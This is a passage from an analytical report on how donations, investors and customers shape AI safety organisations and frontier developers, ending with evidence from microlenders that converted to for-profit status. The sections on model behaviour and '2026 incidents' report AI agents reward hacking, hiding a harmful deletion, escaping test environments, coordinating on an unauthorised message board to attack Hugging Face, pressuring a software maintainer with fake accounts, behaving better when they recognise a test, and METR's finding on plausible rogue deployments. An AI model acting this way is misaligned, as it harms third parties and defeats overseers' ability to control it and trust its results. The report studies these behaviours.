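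## Organisations that avoided commercial products or investors

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all took money on commercial terms, so their histories cannot show what refusing it would have achieved. The closest comparison is with a handful of organisations that had similar fears about AI but turned down customers, investors or both. This comparison is rough because most of them are tiny compared with frontier developers and few have tried to build advanced AI.

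### Safe Superintelligence: investors but no customers

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy a month after he left OpenAI. SSI says on its website that its work is "insulated from short-term commercial pressures" because it plans only one product, a safe AI far more capable than people. But it also plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, so in the race models it would count as one more competitor.

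Sutskever defended the plan in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs on them, and that it is nice to avoid that. He also thought SSI's disadvantage in resources was smaller than it looked, because it had raised $3 billion and its larger rivals spend much of their computing power on serving customers and much of their research effort on product features. Patel replied that OpenAI reportedly spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. At that rate, SSI's $3 billion would last about six months.

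Sutskever answered that researchers do not need the largest computer to show that a new idea works. The researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 chips for any one experiment. His argument is good for finding an idea but weaker for building the finished system, where he conceded that more compute helps.

In July 2026 Nvidia invested in SSI and agreed to supply its newest chips, which NVIDIA (2026) said would increase SSI's compute by "an order of magnitude". The companies did not disclose the sum, but eWeek's *Nvidia Invests Reported $5B in Ilya Sutskever’s SSI* (2026) gives a reported figure of $5 billion. According to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), SSI had by then raised more than $7 billion at a valuation of $32 billion and had released no notable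 model or paper.

SSI reportedly refused an offer from Meta to buy the company. Meta then hired SSI's chief executive, Gross, for its own superintelligence laboratory, which shows that a company that refuses a sale can still lose its people to a rival.

Sutskever had become less sure of the plan before Nvidia invested. When Patel asked whether SSI still meant to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever said "Maybe". He had come to see gradual release as more important, because even most people who work on AI cannot imagine a much more powerful system until they see one. Patel added that aeroplanes and Linux became safer mostly because engineers fixed failures found in use. If they are right, a laboratory that releases nothing avoids market pressure but also loses a chance to make its AI safer by fixing such failures.

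In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. One investor, Gavin Baker, said that SSI, which had just over 50 employees and was set up to work without launch dates, intended to launch its first language model within days. Globes gives no source for the pressure, and nine months before, Sutskever had offered a safety reason for releasing earlier. As with OpenAI's first products, outsiders can't easily tell mission drift from an honest change of mind.

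Because SSI keeps its work secret, rivals cannot copy its safety methods, so for now it adds nothing to b, the risk removed when others adopt good practice. The argument for SSI therefore depends on the chance that it wins with its aims intact.

### Research and advocacy on donations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has relied on donations since 2000. For years it did mathematical research on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims its makers intend. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication first, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It now wants governments to halt frontier AI development. In 2025 two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

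A company with shareholders and lease payments could hardly have changed direction like this. MIRI also had reserves from earlier gifts, and its public appeal for $6 million in late 2025 was its first fundraiser in six years.

MIRI has influenced AI companies, though not in the way it would have liked. It ran the 2010 conference where Hassabis hoped to meet Peter Thiel. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was enjoying the irony, but DeepMind's history supports his claim about its funding. MIRI may therefore have helped to start the AI race, even though it never sold anything or trained a frontier model.

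The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress to have the federal government license powerful AI models. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers in two years, and three congressional offices accepted its edits to draft bills. Congress had not adopted its licensing plan when the centre ran out of money and closed in 2025.

A former employee blamed the closure partly on hiring too quickly and partly on donors' preference for research, and estimated that advocacy gets less than 3% of AI safety donations. One reason to prefer research is that clumsy lobbying can turn an issue partisan, while failed research only wastes money. The employee also admitted that nobody really knows whether the centre made a difference.

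### Donors can leave too

Donations are external capital, and they can disappear faster than investments. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by Sam Bankman-Fried and his associates, granted roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in about six months. FTX went bankrupt that November, and grantees lost money they had been counting on and faced doubts about whether they could keep some of what they had already received. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, returned $1.25 million, and FTX's bankruptcy managers investigated $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received. Anthropic, by contrast, kept the much larger sum that Bankman-Fried had invested, because the managers could recover its value by selling his shares.

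After FTX collapsed, donor-funded groups depended even more on one funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025). It recommends grants to Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. A newsletter essay, *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, puts Coefficient Giving's share at 30–40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research. That estimate is shaky, because the essay gives the same $336 million total once for AI safety and once for all causes. But Coefficient Giving itself agrees that the money is too concentrated. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it asks other donors to correct its blind spots and says it was slow to see that technical safety research had become more valuable.

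Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to fight climate change in 2023 as to AI safety in 2024. It puts climate giving at $9–15 billion, which implies $450–750 million for AI safety, the amount Anthropic now spends on compute in four to seven days.

Donations can vary widely from year to year. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that revenue at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI models safely even if they try to subvert their overseers, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. These figures exaggerate the fall, because American charities often record a multi-year grant in the year it is promised. Redwood stayed open in 2024 by drawing on its assets, and spent $2.9 million.

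A large donor also has preferences that have little to do with the quality of the work. Coefficient Giving says that some conservative groups might do useful work on AI policy but may not suit Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving declined a $1 million request from Coordinal Research, a small safety project whose founder described the field as having "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". A rejected applicant is not neutral, but a start-up founder turned down by one venture firm can usually try dozens of others.

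Much of the new money comes from AI companies' shares. At the offering price, the stock that Anthropic's founders alone have promised to give away was worth 150 to 250 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* relays the worry that, even without anyone giving instructions, groups whose work suits Anthropic will flourish and groups that want to stop it will struggle. Donors paid in Anthropic stock would lose money if a campaign to halt frontier AI succeeded. The essay notes that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. It found no evidence that his job had affected any grant.

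SaferAI is the best evidence against the worry that money from Anthropic's investors and employees will soften criticism of the company. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, yet it has lowered Anthropic's score three times, although it also consistently ranks the company first. One donor's tolerance of criticism doesn't show how thousands of Anthropic employees, whose views of the company vary a good deal, will give.

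One advantage of this kind of wealth is that it grows when AI companies do well, which is probably when the danger is growing too. Safety groups would therefore have the most money when they most needed it. A fall in AI share prices would cut their budgets, but it might also slow the AI race.

### Evaluators and the price of access

METR, a nonprofit that tests whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI, has gone further than most to stay independent. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, which excludes it from most of the new wealth. Even so, its *Updates* page records about $71 million in commitments from a range of foundations and individuals over the six months to August 2026. That would pay for about 16 hours of Anthropic's computing. METR lists 25 technical staff, and its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, says it has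 to compete with AI labs for them.

METR cannot buy access to unreleased models with donations. In 2024 the blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* explained that METR did not have standing arrangements to test models before release, contrary to common belief. By 2026 METR had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it studied the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The main finding, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

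Companies would not welcome that finding, so relying on them for access has not kept METR silent. METR has also published weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal monitoring, which its staff found while working inside the companies. But the companies still have considerable power over it. They give it free use of their models, and no law obliges them to let it in. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* notes that participants had approval over non-public evidence, so readers cannot know what a company held back. The dismissal of Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, suggests that a developer can also restrict an evaluator by disciplining the people who talk to it.

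### Selling safety

Some founders prefer customers to donors. Theorem, which develops tools for proving that software written by AI is correct, began as a nonprofit with a grant from Coefficient Giving. It then became a start-up backed by the investment firm Y Combinator and raised $6 million from investors. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude, in a joint project with Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Goodfire, which sells tools for examining how AI models work internally, raised $50 million in 2025, some of it from Anthropic.

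Supporters of for-profit safety work say that grants come once or twice a year with little feedback, so a nonprofit can spend years on work that impresses donors but helps nobody. They argue that a company learns quickly whether anyone wants what it makes and can raise far more money, and that a founder who gets rich can fund other safety work. They point to computer security, which became a large industry once break-ins grew expensive.

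Customers pay to solve their own problems, but the victims of an AI catastrophe would mostly be other people. A bank has much more reason to buy a tool that stops its chatbot from leaking account details than to pay for research on whether a future model might deceive its makers. Companies that test frontier models also face a conflict of interest, because their best customers are the developers under test. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for the ratings of mortgage securities they issued, and many of those ratings turned out to be far too generous. METR has not accepted payment from frontier developers for its evaluations, which avoids that conflict.

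Developers can also build the product themselves. Coordinal's founder says that frontier laboratories made his safety tools redundant by releasing similar features. This might count as a success for safety, since such features reached many more users, but it left him with nothing to live on.

For-profit safety companies therefore seem best suited to problems that buyers already know they have. If governments required outside testing or made developers liable for harm, there would be more such problems, and the commercial case for these companies would improve even if the companies didn't change.

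### What each backer can withdraw

| Backer | What it can withdraw | How fast | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large donor | The next grant | Usually at renewal, or overnight if the donor is ruined | New priorities, poor results, risk to reputation, a lost fortune |
| Venture investor | The next round of funding | Often a year or more after the last one | Doubt that the shares will rise |
| Developer that grants access | Unreleased models, free usage, information | At once | Embarrassing findings, fear of leaks, no time to help |
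| Customer | Revenue | When the contract ends | A cheaper rival, or a feature the developer now includes |

Investors are slower to leave than donors, and they usually cannot take back what they have paid. Their reasons for leaving are more predictable, but they conflict with a safety mission, because caution can lower the value of the shares. Donors who care about catastrophe have no such reason to leave over caution, but they may leave if a group becomes dull or controversial. A group that wants to say something unwelcome therefore needs either several donors or a few years' savings. MIRI had savings and METR has several donors, but the Center for AI Policy had neither when its funders lost confidence.

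### Whether "no success" describes them

The Center for AI Policy kept its aims but had no clear effect on AI companies, so "no success" roughly describes it, though not outside groups in general. SSI has yet to show an effect.

METR's early work produced the idea that developers should tie their safeguards to the measured abilities of their models. METR says many developers have since adopted policies based on this idea, but this is its own account of its influence, and it shares the credit with Anthropic, which published the first such policy. That influence is also weak, since METR could not stop Anthropic from loosening its policy in February 2026.

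Outsiders did better when they could appeal to someone with legal power, as the critics of OpenAI's restructuring did. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had decided to keep its nonprofit in control after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of both attorneys general. The attorneys general might have insisted on this anyway, but the critics gave them arguments and public support.

In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Its sponsors included two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier. SB 53 binds all the large developers in its scope, whatever their founders believe, which no company can do by setting an example. However, Anthropic, an investor-funded company, endorsed the bill and may have helped it pass.

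None of these groups has stopped anyone from training a frontier model, but they achieved their results with a tiny fraction of the developers' money. With the invented numbers in the risk inequality, outside work worth one percentage point was enough to cancel the advantage of even an incorruptible new developer. Nobody can say whether real outside work is worth that much, but it clearly has some value.

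It is harder to say how much outside work would be possible without safety-minded developers. METR needs models to test and companies willing to give it access. Google and Meta gave it access for the Frontier Risk Report, and Meta was not founded to prevent a catastrophe, so access may not depend entirely on a developer's mission. Both companies might have been less willing if Anthropic and OpenAI had not tried the arrangement with METR first.

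The record also omits many of the organisations needed for a fair comparison. A project that runs out of money in its first year rarely publishes an account of what went wrong, and Coordinal and the Center for AI Policy are known partly because somebody wrote one. Investor-funded failures go unrecorded too, so judging investor funding by Anthropic and OpenAI makes it look more successful than it is. Other organisations are missing from the donor-funded group because they left it. Theorem took investors once it had something to sell, and OpenAI, which was the most ambitious donor-funded AI laboratory for its first three years, is no longer counted as one.

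## Whether safety-minded companies behave differently from their rivals

If compromise has brought partial success, companies that began with a safety mission should be more careful with their own models than other developers, or should have made other developers more careful. Several groups have tried to measure the difference. Most grade documents, since companies publish those voluntarily, but some test the models directly. The two methods produce noticeably different results.

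### What companies put in writing

A frontier safety framework is a company's policy for finding, measuring and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of them for SaferAI on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, the Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

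A company that matched the best existing answer on every criterion would have scored 54%, and Anthropic's score was closer to the median than to that. It stood out most for describing an executive responsible for risk, which earned it 75% on a criterion where the median was zero. But no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most also had little to offer on loss of control, the danger that originally worried many safety-minded founders. Instead of safeguards, they described research they hoped to do.

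These grades measure whether a commitment appears in a document, not whether the company keeps it. Anthropic's grade also dates from before February 2026, when the company made its promise to pause depend on what its rivals do.

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators of whether they had kept these commitments, based on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%.

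OpenAI's high score shows the weakness of this method. Wang and colleagues excluded press coverage and leaks to be fair to the companies, but this let each company control the evidence about itself. Fortune's report that the Superalignment team never got its promised computing power therefore could not lower OpenAI's score.

The six highest scores went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Half of these companies were not founded to prevent a catastrophe. Large, prominent developers may simply document more than others. The commitments were also a poor fit for some signatories, since a company that hardly trains models has few model files to protect. Companies scored lowest on protection against theft, averaging 17%, though they have good reasons not to publish details of their security.

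The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine companies from public material and a survey, up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic averaged 2.66 (a C+), OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01 (both a C), on a scale where an A is worth 4. Elon Musk's xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

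Anthropic led in five of the six areas, and OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with more outside testers. No company scored above a C- on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than people. In the previous edition, every company received a D or an F in that area, Fortune (2025) reported.

The index rewards openness, so a company that answers the survey and publishes its policies can outscore an equally careful company that does neither. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Jaan Tallinn, the Anthropic investor who funds SaferAI, also co-founded the institute, so both groups that rank Anthropic first have some connection to the company. But the index's reviewers objected to Anthropic's "questionable military engagements" and told it to restore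 its promise to pause.

### How their models behave

In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published test results for reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task instead of doing it properly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models in 25 scenarios. The company keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train their models on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

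The table shows some of Gray Swan's results beside the scores for documents. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Company | White House commitments (evidence to 2024) | Safety Index (July 2026) | Share of runs in which the model cheated (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
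| Anthropic | At least 60% | C+ | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5: 4.1% each |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol: 1.1% |
| Google | At least 60% | C | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest cheating rates, which fits the idea that a safety mission makes some difference, but the other results fit it less well. OpenAI did better than Anthropic, which has the stronger reputation for safety. Google owns DeepMind, the oldest safety-minded laboratory, but one of Google's models did worse than Grok. Cheating rates among Google's models also differ by up to 55 percentage points. A company's mission cannot explain a gap between its own models, so how developers train each model probably matters more.

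The small gap between OpenAI and Anthropic may not mean much. The published rate averages 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. One scenario could therefore account for the whole difference between Astra and Fable.

An earlier test put the two companies in the opposite order. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, checked for cheating in its hacking tests, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of 475 runs, and three OpenAI models in 11.4% to 14.1%. The difference between Opus 4.7 and the OpenAI model that cheated least is about 11 runs, which could easily be chance.

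According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, so AISI thinks the details of training strongly influence how much a model cheats. When asked afterwards, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. After a setup error made its task impossible, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

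Gray Swan also measures how easily users can trick a model into helping with weapons. Single attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the rates were 1.4% and 5.7%. Unlike policy grades, these rates measure behavior that could directly hurt people, but they cover misuse and are little evidence of whether a model would escape its developer's control.

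### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

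The same month, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person who was not part of the test, the model attacked just as often. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

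OpenAI disclosed two more escapes on the day AISI's case became public, including one in which an agent broke into a real website (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). By mid-October it had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents.

The two companies with the best scores also had the most alarming incidents on record. This doesn't show that their models are more dangerous than others, because both companies run many tests, let outsiders investigate and publish at least some of what goes wrong. A developer that did none of this would have a cleaner record. Their models are also among the most capable, and a weaker model might have tried the same attacks and failed. Still, a safety mission and a good framework did not prevent the kind of failures these companies were founded to prevent.

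The incidents also make low cheating rates harder to interpret. OpenAI's newest model had the best result in Gray Swan's test four months after the Hugging Face attack, so the company may have fixed much of the problem. But AISI found that newer Claude models, which attacked less often than Mythos 5, also wrote more often that they were being tested. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its score will be a poor guide to how it behaves in real use.

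People inside the companies know more about unreleased models than any of these graders. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that a model is not safe just because it stays inside the company.

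Axios's report is useful evidence that the danger is not only a marketing story, because staff with shares in these companies stand to lose money if their best models stay unreleased. But it is weak evidence about whether the companies differ from their rivals. "Many" could mean a tenth of the staff or nearly all of them, and employees with doubts have more reason to talk to a reporter. Companies that recruit people who worry about AI will have worried employees whatever their models are like. The report also did not cover Google, Meta or xAI, where staff may be just as anxious or may have had less reason to look for problems. The two companies' decisions about these models will be much better evidence than their employees' fears.

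### Who copied whom

Even if safety-minded companies behaved no better than others, they could still lower the total risk by making everyone more careful. This benefit is b in the risk inequality. Frontier safety frameworks are the best test of it because the date of every step is known.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, make commitments to the White House |
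| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| October 2023 | Leading developers publish safety policies at the British government's request, before its AI summit |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise governments to publish frameworks |
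| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI publish frameworks or drafts, at the deadline agreed in Seoul |
| September 2025 | California makes frameworks compulsory for the largest developers |

OpenAI published a safety policy within three months of Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind did so within eight. All three policies tie safeguards to a model's measured abilities. We would expect this pattern in a "race to the top", where companies adopt their rivals' safety practices.

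But the companies could have arrived at the same design without copying one another. The design goes back to METR's early work, and METR worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2023. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI, as had Anthropic's founders. People who had shared offices and read the same drafts would probably have written similar policies without trying to match a competitor. If so, METR, a nonprofit funded by donations, deserves much of the credit, and rivals might have adopted frameworks without Anthropic.

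Governments clearly had the most influence on the companies that published frameworks later. Nine of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded appeared after the Seoul summit, several of them right at the deadline. The Future of Life Institute also links the fuller frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published in 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Government pressure was not always enough, though. Mistral and the Chinese company now called Z.ai both signed the promise in Seoul, but two years later the institute was still urging them to publish a full framework.

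All three explanations are probably part of the history. A small circle of researchers developed the idea, Anthropic showed that a company could adopt it and stay in business, and governments then asked other companies to do the same. Stelling and colleagues point out that one company's commitment is evidence against the claim that such commitments are impractical, which would have helped officials in Seoul. On this account, b is above zero, but Anthropic can claim only part of it because it also depended on governments.

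Most companies' safety frameworks also had little substance, with a median score of 18%. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to weaken before governments have established a durable replacement.

Filters against biological weapons are a better example of a costly practice that spread. Anthropic turned them on for its strongest model in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced strong biological safeguards two months later. No law required either to do so. But both companies' models may simply have become dangerous enough to need filters at about the same time, and they had already promised safeguards if that happened.

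Amodei claims that much of this copying happens because recruits tell the companies they turned down about the responsible practice that persuaded them to go elsewhere. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect, and that people underestimate this influence because it happens quietly.

The mechanism is plausible, because AI researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects whom they can hire. But Amodei names no practice or company, and he says only that rivals become more interested in a practice, not that they adopt it. He also hears mainly from people who chose Anthropic, not from those who joined a rival because it moved faster. So far his word is the only evidence for his account, which a former recruiter at OpenAI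 or Google could confirm or refute.

### What spread in the other direction

Carelessness can spread in the same way. The largest change in release habits on record started at one safety-minded company, OpenAI, and soon reached the other two. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had been developing a chatbot for years without offering it to the general public, but it announced Bard on 6 February 2023. Anthropic released Claude that March, after holding it back since the previous spring.

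Testing times may have shrunk as well. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check some new models. One of the newspaper's sources said testers had discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months. Shorter tests aren't always worse, though, because better tools can make testing faster.

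Meta and the three safety-minded companies have also weakened or dropped their promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger limit, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some now say whether they pause will depend on what competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Ten months later, Anthropic made its promise to pause conditional. It may not have copied OpenAI, since it had reserved from the beginning the right to do something similar. Stelling and colleagues warn that if companies measure risk against one another, they could all lower their standards together while each still follows its own policy.

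AI companies have also loosened their limits on military work. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, Meta opened its models to American defence agencies in November 2024, and Google deleted its ban on weapons in February 2025. The companies had a common customer and faced the same political pressure, so they may have acted independently. It is also hard to tell whether companies copied each other's safety frameworks, and it would be inconsistent to assume copying only when the behaviour is good.

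Bad practice seems to have spread faster than good practice. Google responded to ChatGPT in less than ten weeks, but Meta and xAI published safety frameworks 17 months after Anthropic did, and only after promising governments that they would. ChatGPT was an unusually large shock, so these two cases can't establish a general rule. Still, companies have a financial reason to copy successful products faster than precautions, which usually cost money.

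Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, uses the cases of Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft to argue that competition leaves ethics teams in place but takes away their influence, partly because shorter development cycles give them less time. The argument fits what happened to Superalignment, but the evidence is weak because Frimpong relies on public documents and measures no effect. All four companies also faced strong competition, so the study can't compare them with a company that faced less.

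### Why no ranking isolates the effect of money

A fair test of the effect of investors' money would compare frontier developers that depend on external capital with similar ones that do not, but all of them depend on it. Anthropic and OpenAI have investors, and Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory spend their parent companies' money. DeepSeek was funded by the profits of its founder's hedge fund, without venture investors pressing it for a return, and it still failed the Safety Index.

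The source of a company's capital doesn't explain its score either. Venture investors backed both Anthropic, which came first in the Safety Index, and Mistral, which came last. Google DeepMind, which earned a C, and xAI, which failed, both belong to much larger companies.

The index puts the three companies that began with a safety mission in the top three of nine places. If the order were random, this would happen once in 84 times. But these companies also train three of the most capable model families and have had years of attention from journalists and regulators. Either could raise their grades. It is also debatable which companies count as safety-minded. Musk helped found OpenAI because he feared AI, and later founded xAI, which has one of the worst records in these comparisons.

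Comparing one company before and after it took investors' money would remove some of these differences. OpenAI is the obvious candidate, but its models, staff and competitors all changed after 2019, and nobody graded AI companies on safety until years later. Safe Superintelligence would also be a useful comparison because it has investors but was set up to avoid having customers, but none of the three rankings based on documents includes it.

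## Mission-driven firms in other industries

Several hundred American hospitals and dozens of charities that lend to the poor have become for-profit companies, and researchers have records of what many of them did before and after the change. Nobody has comparable data for AI, so these records can help estimate k, the chance that an organisation's aims survive its funding. However, the missions of hospitals and lenders are very different from preventing a catastrophe.

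### Charities that became lenders for profit

Microlenders make very small loans to people ordinary banks turn away. Most started as charities. Some became companies because donations could not pay for the growth they wanted, which is much the same reason OpenAI did.

The most famous of them, Compartamos, began in 1990 as a Mexican charity that lent mainly to poor women in rural areas. It had 60,000 borrowers in 2000, when it moved its lending into a for-profit company. Its annual growth then rose from 24% to 46%, and it had 616,000 borrowers by the end of 2006. In April 2007 its shareholders sold about 30% of their shares to the public for roughly $450 million. They had paid about $6 million for all their shares, so they had earned about 100% a year for eight years. According to CGAP (2007), a consortium of aid donors that had helped to fund the charity, none of this money went to Compartamos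 itself, because the offering included no new shares.

Much of the profit came from borrowers. Compartamos earned 86% a year in interest on its loans in 2005, and borrowers paid more than 100% including tax. The median microlender worldwide earned about 31%. Part of the difference was unavoidable, since Compartamos made unusually small loans and a small loan takes about as much staff time as a large one. CGAP calculated that Compartamos would still have needed to earn 68% to be as profitable as an ordinary Mexican bank. About a fifth of the interest therefore went towards profits above that level.

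Compartamos's managers, not profit-seeking investors, chose these rates. The original charity, the nonprofit ACCION and the World Bank's private lending arm together owned 68% of the shares. Compartamos had raised its rates when Mexico's currency collapsed in 1995, and the managers kept them high afterwards to pay for faster growth, because they wanted to reach a million poor women as soon as possible. CGAP thinks this was defensible while Compartamos was a charity and any surplus had to help poor Mexicans. From 2000, however, almost a third of the surplus belonged to private shareholders, most of them directors and managers. CGAP also doubts that growth required such high profits, since many socially minded investors were eager to put money into lenders like Compartamos.

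*To whom should we be fair?* (Ashta and Hudon, 2009) reports that Compartamos's public offering caused an outcry that forced managers to lower their interest rates. Lower rates may not have cost the shareholders anything. *Long-Run Price Elasticities of Demand for Credit* (Karlan and Zinman, 2020) studied rates that Compartamos varied at random across 80 regions. By the third year, each 1% cut in the rate raised the amount borrowed by about 2.9%. Profits rose from the second year, though the estimate is imprecise, and an earlier version of the study (Karlan and Zinman, 2013) reported no change in profits. If either result is right, the conflict between mission and profit was smaller than it looked. Some of the costs of caution in AI may also be exaggerated, but a developer can't test that by randomly varying how careful it is from region to region.

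Compartamos went on making tiny loans. Critics of commercial microfinance worry more about lenders that leave the poor for better-off customers. Researchers usually measure this drift by average loan size. Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, examined 379 lenders in 74 countries between 1998 and 2008 and found no drift in the industry as a whole. The average loan was smaller in 2007 than in 1999, although average income in developing countries almost doubled over roughly the same period. Lenders that earned more per customer tended to make larger loans, but high costs had a stronger effect on loan size than high profits (0.85 compared with 0.54, with all variables on a common scale). Mersland and Strøm conclude that a lender can earn more without abandoning the poor if it becomes more efficient.

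An industry average can hide drift among the few lenders that convert. *Institutional transformation and mission drift in microfinance* (Wagenaar, 2012) uses data on 1,558 lenders, including 43 charities that became for-profit and 16 that changed their legal form but stayed nonprofit. Loans at the 43 averaged 51% of national income per person after conversion, compared with 34% at charities. After adjustment for size, age and other differences, the share of women among their borrowers was also about 4 percentage points lower. The 16 that stayed nonprofit did not differ significantly from charities that never converted. This suggests that the pursuit of profit, rather than the new legal form alone, changed whom lenders served, although 16 is a small group.

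D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues (2016), in *From NGOs to banks*, studied 66 lenders that converted from charities to shareholder-owned companies. They used records from before the conversion to predict the lenders' results without it, and attributed the difference between the predicted and actual results to the conversion.

| Average across the lenders | Before | After | Part attributed to conversion |
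|---|---|---|---|
| Interest earned on loans | 39.5% | 33.6% | 3.9 points lower |
| Operating costs, as a share of loans | 31.1% | 21.8% | 1.1 points lower |
| Size of loan | $566 | $1,368 | Not estimated |
| Number of savers | 8,241 | 53,117 | Not estimated |

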